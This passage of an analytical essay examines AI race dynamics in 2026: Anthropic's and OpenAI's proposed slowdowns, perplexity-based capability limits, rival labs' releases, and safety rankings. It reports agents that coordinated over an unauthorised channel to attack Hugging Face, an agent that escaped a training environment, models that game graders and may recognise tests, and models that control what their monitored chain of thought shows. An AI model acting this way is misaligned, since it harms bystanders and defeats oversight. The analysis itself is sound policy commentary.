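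Investors can't vote to make Anthropic move faster. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board. On other matters that shareholders decide, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Mowshowitz points out that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not really a safety body. The founders therefore have most of the say over whether to slow down.

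Financial pressure can still influence them without a vote. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so a company that stops releasing models will soon have little new to sell. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose, and the prospectus lists possible conflicts between the two as a risk to investors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

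### Whom would the law protect?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Clark and Amodei are sincere, but their proposals could still favour Anthropic.

The law Amodei proposes in his second essay would exempt small start-ups but not a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Such a company would have to pay for tests and evaluators and wait 60 to 90 days, despite having far less money than Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, adds that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

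A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was much weaker than the essay. According to Tech Trenches' account of the 37 pages that leaked in October, only the Commerce Department could ask to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on reporting risks and incidents, including, critics said, parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Two days after the first report of the draft, an Anthropic policy staffer promised to change that language.

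The essay's position on state laws was much closer to what the critics had asked for. This may mean that Anthropic listened, or that it says one thing to the public and another to legislators, as Tech Trenches suspects. The text of the next bill Anthropic supports should make that clearer, since Amodei has not yet named a bill or a sponsor for the speed limit. Involving a judge, as in the leaked draft, would be one way to address Le Pogam's worry about officials, but it would slow action in an emergency.

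### Leading and racing

Mowshowitz has a more basic objection, which would apply even if Anthropic kept every promise. He argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic pushes others both to race and to compete on safety. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the industry's best safety practices are badly inadequate. Since Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place, it's not obvious why Anthropic has to be in front.

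Amodei replies that leading the field strengthens Anthropic's pull on its rivals, and that staying out would leave the frontier to less careful companies or authoritarian states. This was easier to argue in 2021, when Anthropic was a small newcomer and its rivals would have gone on without it. By autumn 2026 its models were among the best in the world and its annualised revenue was higher than OpenAI's, so Anthropic itself was setting much of the pace that it says it can't slow alone.

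Anthropic also depends on the process it wants to limit. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", with AI doing more and more of the research, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The company also warned in the filing that using AI in research may make models more capable faster than it can develop safeguards for them, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Amodei distinguishes this from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, and calls the full version ill-advised for any company. The distinction is real, but a company that automates a little more of its research with each model will gradually approach the full version, and someone will have to decide where to stop.

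Anthropic's example may also persuade people that building superintelligence is acceptable. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, said in a recorded debate that Anthropic's work "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, Rob Miles, thought the company was well placed to work on safety but should tell governments that it would be better if nobody were approaching superintelligence. Amodei now says part of what Miles wanted, calling for a law that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.

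## OpenAI: from a promise to stop competing to a proposed limit on superintelligence

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise that, taken literally, could have ended its part in the race. It worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It meant to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

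In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a promise to stop competing could do more good than almost any other, because the leader can be completely safe if the second team has convincingly agreed to withdraw. OpenAI's promise wasn't that convincing, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, which gave it a reason to keep competing.

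The clause works best if there is one clear leader. At the start of 2026 the top American companies were at most about two months apart. If one of them has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, the others probably do too, and none clearly reaches that point first. OpenAI never announced that a rival had met the condition. It came nearest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and, Reuters reported at the time, approached Anthropic about a merger. But the board was looking for a new chief executive, and Amodei declined.

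OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 no longer include the promise to stop competing, according to Euronews (2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. His argument is a serious objection to the old promise, since helping the leader to finish could leave one company with enormous power. But his solution includes no circumstance in which OpenAI would stop competing.

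### Waiting and the compute overhang

In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the Charter clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as protection against reckless competition. The post also argued for building AGI soon. It distinguished how soon AGI arrives from how quickly much more capable systems follow, a transition people in the field call takeoff. OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, and that arriving early made a slow takeoff more likely.

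The reason was compute overhang, a stock of computing power much larger than AI developers are using. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, and the stock of AI chips grows 2.3-fold a year, then finding the idea four years later would leave developers about 28 times as many chips to run it on. They could then scale up within months instead of waiting for factories, so people would have less time to adapt. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* partly attributes the boom after ChatGPT to a similar overhang, because the chip industry was already enormous. The World Wide Web had also spread quickly because people already had computers and telephone lines.

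This argument works only if chips accumulate at about the same rate whatever AI companies do. But manufacturers build specialised AI chips largely because AI companies order them, including OpenAI, which has commitments of around $750 billion. If the leading companies had waited, many of those chips and data centres wouldn't exist. Rapid development uses up the existing overhang, but it also funds hardware that could create another.

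OpenAI could reply that chips in constant use are not an overhang, and that a steady series of models gives society time to adjust. This is fair as long as the chips stay in the same use, but a company can move them from serving customers to research almost overnight. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a similar danger for any slowdown that moves compute out of research. A company could move it back and produce a sudden spike in progress.

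### Less testing and conditional safeguards

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside testers had to assess new models from months to days. People involved in the tests blamed pressure to release quickly. One who had worked on GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

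Automation can shorten tests for known dangers, but it helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now says the next important abilities may be of that kind.

In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards a dangerous model needs. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

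The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI achieves less by refusing the same help. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's badly contained agents don't make OpenAI's any less dangerous, and a second such system adds another chance of an accident. The clause also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards, which is how people fear a race to the bottom would happen.

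### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

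In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after that run started. On 6 September Pachocki published an essay calling for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns until laboratories shared safety standards. He thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI, but warned against using that need as an excuse for recklessness.

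Later that month, another agent escaped a training environment and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Exame, reported that the model had done worse on safety tests.

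These decisions are better evidence of restraint than the Charter clause, because they interrupted work while strong rivals were close. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, but the company has published no estimate, and the weak debut of GPT-6.2 is another likely cause of its flat autumn sales.

OpenAI has at least resumed releasing models, since GPT-6.2 was out by late November. Altman and Brockman describe the September pause in the past tense, but they don't say when training resumed or which safeguards made OpenAI confident enough to restart it.

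### What perplexity measures

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits for future models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, his essay, recommends basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

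perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

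Researchers usually report the logarithm, also called cross-entropy loss. In the example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own internal code that it keeps out of training. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
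| about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further "transformative" abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki supports the measure because pretraining creates most of a model's latent abilities, and later training brings them out. Benchmarks go out of date, whereas every generation of models can be tested on predicting text. But nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which score. Someone who sets a limit at 0.70 therefore can't say what models beyond it could do, and that uncertainty is also the main reason to stop and check before crossing it.

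### A sudden acceleration

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

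The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), but notes that OpenAI used little test data. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused much of it. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems and then quickly used the computing power that had become available in the meantime. This would have been a small compute overhang, created without a pause.

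Pachocki largely agrees about the past. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But he worries about 2027. OpenAI's models went rather abruptly from failing at open mathematical problems to solving one after another, and he thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was important for safety progress to increase relative to capability progress, and its chief scientist is now warning that safety could fall behind.

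### Comparing laboratories

A limit shared by all models needs a measurement that is comparable across them, but perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "unlikely" a probability of 0.25. One treats it as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into "un" and "likely", gives each a probability of 0.5, and has a perplexity of 2, even though it predicts the word equally well. Measuring the loss per character instead would solve this particular problem.

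Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on a lot of code in OpenAI's style will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable rival. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, it judged the models by ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. In its small experiments, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If the same holds at the frontier, much of the progress that a limit is supposed to control comes from changes in training data, which also make scores hard to compare.

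Larsen and his co-authors think a competent third party could fairly easily put together a shared test set. They worry more about cheating. For example, a company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The first Z in the test would then have a probability of zero, making the perplexity infinite and the model look incapable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether a company was cheating if it changed its tokens or trained its model to predict several of them at once. Inspectors would need to see the data and the training code, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

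It's also unclear how much a given improvement means, because some text is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible loss is 0.6, cutting the loss from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while the smaller cut from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third. If the lowest possible loss is 0.3, the same cuts remove about 12% and 13%. So nobody can confidently space successive limits evenly.

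### Gains that perplexity misses

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models useful. A model can write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. When developers reward chains that lead to correct answers, the model gets much better at hard problems, although its pretraining loss hasn't changed.

Anthropic's chief science officer made this his main objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and said that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

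| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the strongest of the four. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A strict limit on pretraining set in 2023 would therefore not have prevented most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

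Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more training by reward. When the rewards have flaws, that training can teach agents to chase scores, which seems to be what went wrong in July. In Anthropic's recent tests, its models with more pretraining scored slightly better on alignment, ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). He cautions that the larger models may also be better at recognising a test.

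OpenAI has a reasonable defence, though. Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements", and pretraining deserves separate attention because it affects monitoring. People can read a chain of thought, but a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts this and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked to. A limit on pretraining would therefore restrain a kind of progress that is particularly hard to monitor.

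A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it covers a better model even if the developer found a way to train it with less computation. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with far less, so a computing limit at that level would have missed most of them.

### A pause that stores up progress

If companies obey a limit on perplexity but keep studying pretraining, they accumulate improvements they aren't allowed to use. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, while their stock of chips grows 2.3-fold each year. After two years under the limit, they could put about 48 times as much effective computing power into the next model. When the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could be very sudden. A developer outside the agreement could also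 get the unused methods through theft or a leak.

OpenAI made this argument against waiting in 2023, and neither Pachocki's essay nor the post by Altman and Brockman answers it. In response, Larsen and his co-authors accept that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, but argue that a slowdown is a mistake only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. Regulators could also lift a limit gradually, or never. Larsen's group would prefer to restrict pretraining research as well, so that fewer unused improvements pile up.

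Larsen and his colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity by itself, though they prefer other proposals. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for a company to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, and that system could then find ways to improve AI despite the limit. They see the limit mainly as a first standard that companies could extend.

### A limit without a number

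On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay on pacing, Altman and Brockman, one of the largest donors to the campaign for speed, published OpenAI's broader proposal. They set out two principles:

1. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.
2. A developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it goes past each capability threshold.

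The second principle resembles Anthropic's original scaling policy, applied to everybody. The first goes further, because Altman and Brockman would apply it even to a perfectly aligned system. They argue that people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Amodei wants progress to wait for safety work, but this principle could rule out building some systems for now even if that work had succeeded.

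Perplexity is a poor guide to that first principle. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but a score on OpenAI's internal code includes no comparison with people. It can show that one model predicts that code better than another, but not how far either is from human intelligence.

For the first threshold, they would make further progress depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. As an example of a suitable milestone, Pachocki suggests developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. That is more concrete than a general promise to be safe, but somebody still has to decide how reliable the new monitors must be, and whether a model that knows they are there can get around them.

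As Constantin points out, the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess about where new abilities will appear, and he doesn't propose it as the limit. In a post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." He admitted that the proposal was "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

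The level of the limit would also determine which companies it disadvantages. The first company to reach a common limit has to wait while the others catch up, so the limit hurts the leader and helps anyone behind. OpenAI has given competitors useful information by publishing its curve, which suggests that it is serious about the proposal. But laboratories' scores aren't yet comparable, so outsiders can't tell from the curves whether OpenAI is offering to give up a lead in pretraining or asking a rival to give one up.

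## Google, Meta and xAI: what rivals did while two laboratories slowed

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back parts of their work while Google, Meta and xAI carried on. Those months are a partial test of what happens when a company slows down without a deal. Its rivals might copy it, as Amodei's "race to the top" requires, use the time to overtake it, or ignore it.

| 2026 | Statements | New models |
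|---|---|---|
| 12–15 September | Amodei calls for slower progress; Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree, Zuckerberg doesn't | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5.5; OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 30 September | | Google: Gemini 4 Argon, for selected partners |
| 12–13 October | Zuckerberg again rejects a joint slowdown | Meta: Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full; Google: Argon, general release |
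| 28 October | | Google: Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected partners |
| 9–10 November | Musk says Grok 4.8 still needs work | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; Meta: Muse Ember; Google: Carbon, wider release |
| By 13 November | | Google: Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| By the end of November | Pachocki proposes limits on future models | Google: Gemini 4 Neon; OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a training delay; Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence; Kavukcuoglu calls the frontier "priority zero" | |
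| 4 December | Kaplan objects to limits based on perplexity alone | |

Anthropic and OpenAI kept selling new models, so their rivals still had new products to compete with. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released its sibling, GPT-6.1 Sol. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, described the run of launches around that time as busy even by the industry's standards. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 publicly on 9 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The delay Amodei announced three weeks later applied to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model and didn't take any existing model off the market.

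The list also mixes large models with small ones. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember as a match for Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost. Google sells Hydrogen and Neon largely on speed and price. Cheaper models give more people, including criminals, access to existing abilities, but they don't by themselves produce the frontier advances that Amodei wants to slow.

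### Google

Google was in difficulty before Amodei called for a slowdown. On 5 August Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini's development. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026), an AFP report. By then Gemini 3.5 Pro, which observers had expected in June, still hadn't appeared. Two of Google's best-known researchers had also left, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic.

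Hassabis supports slowing down if the risks become severe. In July he proposed an industry standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The day after Amodei's September essay, The Tribune's *Direction is correct* quoted Hassabis as saying that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Eleven weeks later, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero", as Mathur reported.

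The two men may not disagree, since someone can want every company to slow down together and still refuse to go first. But Hassabis no longer runs Gemini, so his support for a joint slowdown is a poor guide to Google's schedule. Kavukcuoglu also gave a commercial reason not to go first. Users of Google's new models, he said, "were prepared to move to different platforms" when they saw something that worked better, Mint reports. A company that waits could lose those users.

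Google released Argon cautiously. At first only its own staff and vetted cybersecurity partners could use the model, through a scheme called Fairwind that lets defenders look for flaws in their software before attackers have the same tool. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reports that Google was also strengthening its test environments, monitoring the model's reasoning and actions so that it could stop them, and taking part in the US government's voluntary review of new models. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

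Google repeated the procedure with Carbon. It released the model to defenders on 28 October and to paying customers on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). The wait was 13 days, the same as the previous one. Two cases are weak evidence, but the match suggests that Google may have set the length of the wait in advance instead of waiting for a particular test result.

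The restriction also applied only to people outside Google. Thousands of employees were already using Argon when the company announced it, and a team of Argon agents had found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. A staged release gives defenders a head start on criminals, but it does not stop a model from helping to build its successor, which is the risk that Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses.

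Neon replaced Argon after about seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so an outside assessor who studied Argon at that speed would have finished after Neon came out.

### Meta

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. In a post on 15 September, he argued that each laboratory already has reason to slow down when safety requires it, because users don't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" and hadn't asked anyone else to wait. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reproduces part of the post.

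The delay is a fair point in his favour, because it doesn't seem to have hurt Meta much. The Muse assistant came out in September and became the most downloaded program in the main US app stores. By 12 October Meta's shares had risen about 22% since its launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. (Nobody outside Meta can check how much of the delay went on safety and how much on ordinary problems with the product.)

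But the incentives that Zuckerberg describes work best when the harm falls on the customer. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hadn't asked them to do anything. Liability can help such victims too, but only up to what a company can pay, and no company could cover the damage from a catastrophe.

Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products that serve people rather than to "racing towards recursive self-improvement". If other companies did the same, less computing power would go to the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei. But Zuckerberg gave no figure, and "most" could still leave almost half of a very large supply for research.

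Meta is still competing at the frontier. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the October models "the next step on our scaling ladder". Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on a capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Argon, both at 53. Those figures come from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

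At the launch, Zuckerberg said he was closer to believing that companies could engineer AI "with normal guardrails" than to what he called the anthropomorphic vision of it. Meta's evidence includes a 0% rate of harmful actions on its tests for misaligned agents, according to SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. That result is encouraging, but the tests may be too easy, or the model may recognise them. The July break-in began when a normal guardrail, a locked test environment, failed.

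### xAI

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause. When he launched the company that July, he said he would pause AI if he could but that this didn't seem realistic. In 2024 xAI took about four months to build Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis that was one of the largest in the world.

By July 2026 he was telling The Economist that competitors should review one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find flaws that a government tester might miss, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate those flaws and a chance to learn trade secrets. In September he wrote "Dario is right" and reshared one of his warnings from 2023, adding that he had "been sounding the alarm on AI for a long time", according to Financial Express (2026).

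These apparent reversals are consistent if Musk would like everybody to slow down but won't do it alone. He has not indicated what he would give up. A joint slowdown would probably suit xAI, which is behind. On 10 November Musk admitted that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. IBTimes UK notes that he gave no independent results to support this.

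Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining, and Musk said his engineers had spent a long time cleaning data and rewriting software. He did not present the wait as a safety measure, though someone who saw only the release dates could easily have mistaken it for caution.

### What the dates can show

Most of these models were well under way before Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. Argon was in use across Google 18 days later, and Muse Wonder came out of a 14-month effort to rebuild Meta's AI work. The releases of autumn 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how rivals reacted to the pauses. Their reaction would appear in the training runs they started afterwards, but the companies don't publish their training schedules.

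Google released four models in seven weeks, perhaps to exploit its rivals' hesitation. The burst may also just be delayed work arriving all at once, since Argon was Google's first flagship since February. Kavukcuoglu attributed the pace to AI helping to build AI, which would speed up releases whatever Anthropic did.

The laboratories may have had several motives for pausing. In August Siegler mentioned cynics who suspected them of shutting out competitors, cutting costs before selling shares, or running out of computing power. He also pointed out that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable letting others lead. Not every rich company, then, tries to catch up when the leaders slow down, although these two own stakes in the leaders and so have less need to.

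Public support for a slowdown doesn't seem to have committed anyone to one, since Google kept releasing models and Musk kept preparing them. Anthropic also seems to have kept its position through late November despite its partial restraint. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that Fable 5.2 still led the Artificial Analysis index at its most expensive setting and tied with its closest rivals at a cheaper one. Any setback should come later, when the model whose training Anthropic postponed is due.

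OpenAI's pause didn't guarantee a well-behaved model either. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra brilliant at hard problems, bad at working out what the user wanted, and inclined to produce whatever an AI grader would reward. That is one critic's judgement, but Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

### Late documents and conditional promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and known risks, until 16 April. Google said the first release had been experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking the promises about openness it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

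xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised it in public.

Both delays fit the idea that competition makes companies careless, since a company in a hurry will launch first and do the paperwork afterwards. But Anthropic faced the same rivals that spring, and it published a system card of more than 100 pages on the day it released Claude Opus 4. Competition may have encouraged the delays without making them unavoidable. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late, though outsiders can't tell whether they were until they see it.

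Legal pressure seems to have influenced xAI more than its rivals' example did. In late 2025 users found that Grok would sexualise photographs of real women and children. British, Californian and European authorities opened investigations in January 2026 (Anirban, 2026, *Grok Is a Straight Shooter*). X has since limited image editing to paying subscribers, and says it blocks edits that put real people in swimwear or underwear where such edits are illegal.

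Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reasoned that some precautions protect society much less if only one company takes them, so whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under its own framework, published the same month, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. The rule would therefore restrict Meta less if a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack.

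OpenAI's April 2025 clause about rivals' safeguards has a similar effect. Under these policies, one careless release could loosen the rules at three companies. Loosening rules in response to a rival is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. The clauses only permit lower standards, so they are better evidence that the companies expected pressure than that they gave in to it.

### The AI Safety Index

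The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, also grades companies on safety. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, eight outside experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. They worked from published material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and the institute averaged their grades:

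| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI. Good marks in other areas, such as whistleblower policies, raise the average, so a company can get a C+ overall while nearly failing in the area that matters most to people who fear superintelligence.

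Google DeepMind complained that its safety work went well beyond what the July 2025 edition of the index captured. This is a weakness of the method, which rewards companies for publishing and penalises those that do careful work in private. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, so its choice of indicators reflects a view that Zuckerberg, for one, doesn't share. The grades came before the 2026 pauses, Muse Wonder and the Gemini 4 series.

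The three American companies with the strongest models at the time got the best grades, while xAI and Meta, which were trying to catch up, got Ds. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts something like this, because in it a team that is behind can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader. But the leaders may also have scored better because they had larger safety teams and more attention from governments, and because Anthropic's founders had started the company partly out of concern for safety. A better test would follow one company's grades as it caught up with the leaders. Meta is now a good candidate, since its October model came close to the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

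## The United States and China: is there a race between states?

Americans who oppose a slowdown usually say that China would catch up. They think it matters more whether an American or a Chinese company reaches AGI first than whether Anthropic or Google does. They assume that winning would be worth the risk and that China is trying to win the same race.

### The argument for getting there first

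Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected AI to take over AI research soon after AGI was built, and to make about a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. His example of what a technological lead can do in war was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence could produce decades of military technology in a year or two, a country with a short lead in AI might win just as easily.

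Aschenbrenner also thought a large lead would make AI safer. A country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stop for some months at the most dangerous point to work on alignment. So he wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies. He expected the government to bring the laboratories into a national project by about 2028. Once the United States was far enough ahead, he thought, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

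In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme to reach AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This was first on the commission's list of recommendations. The commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme.
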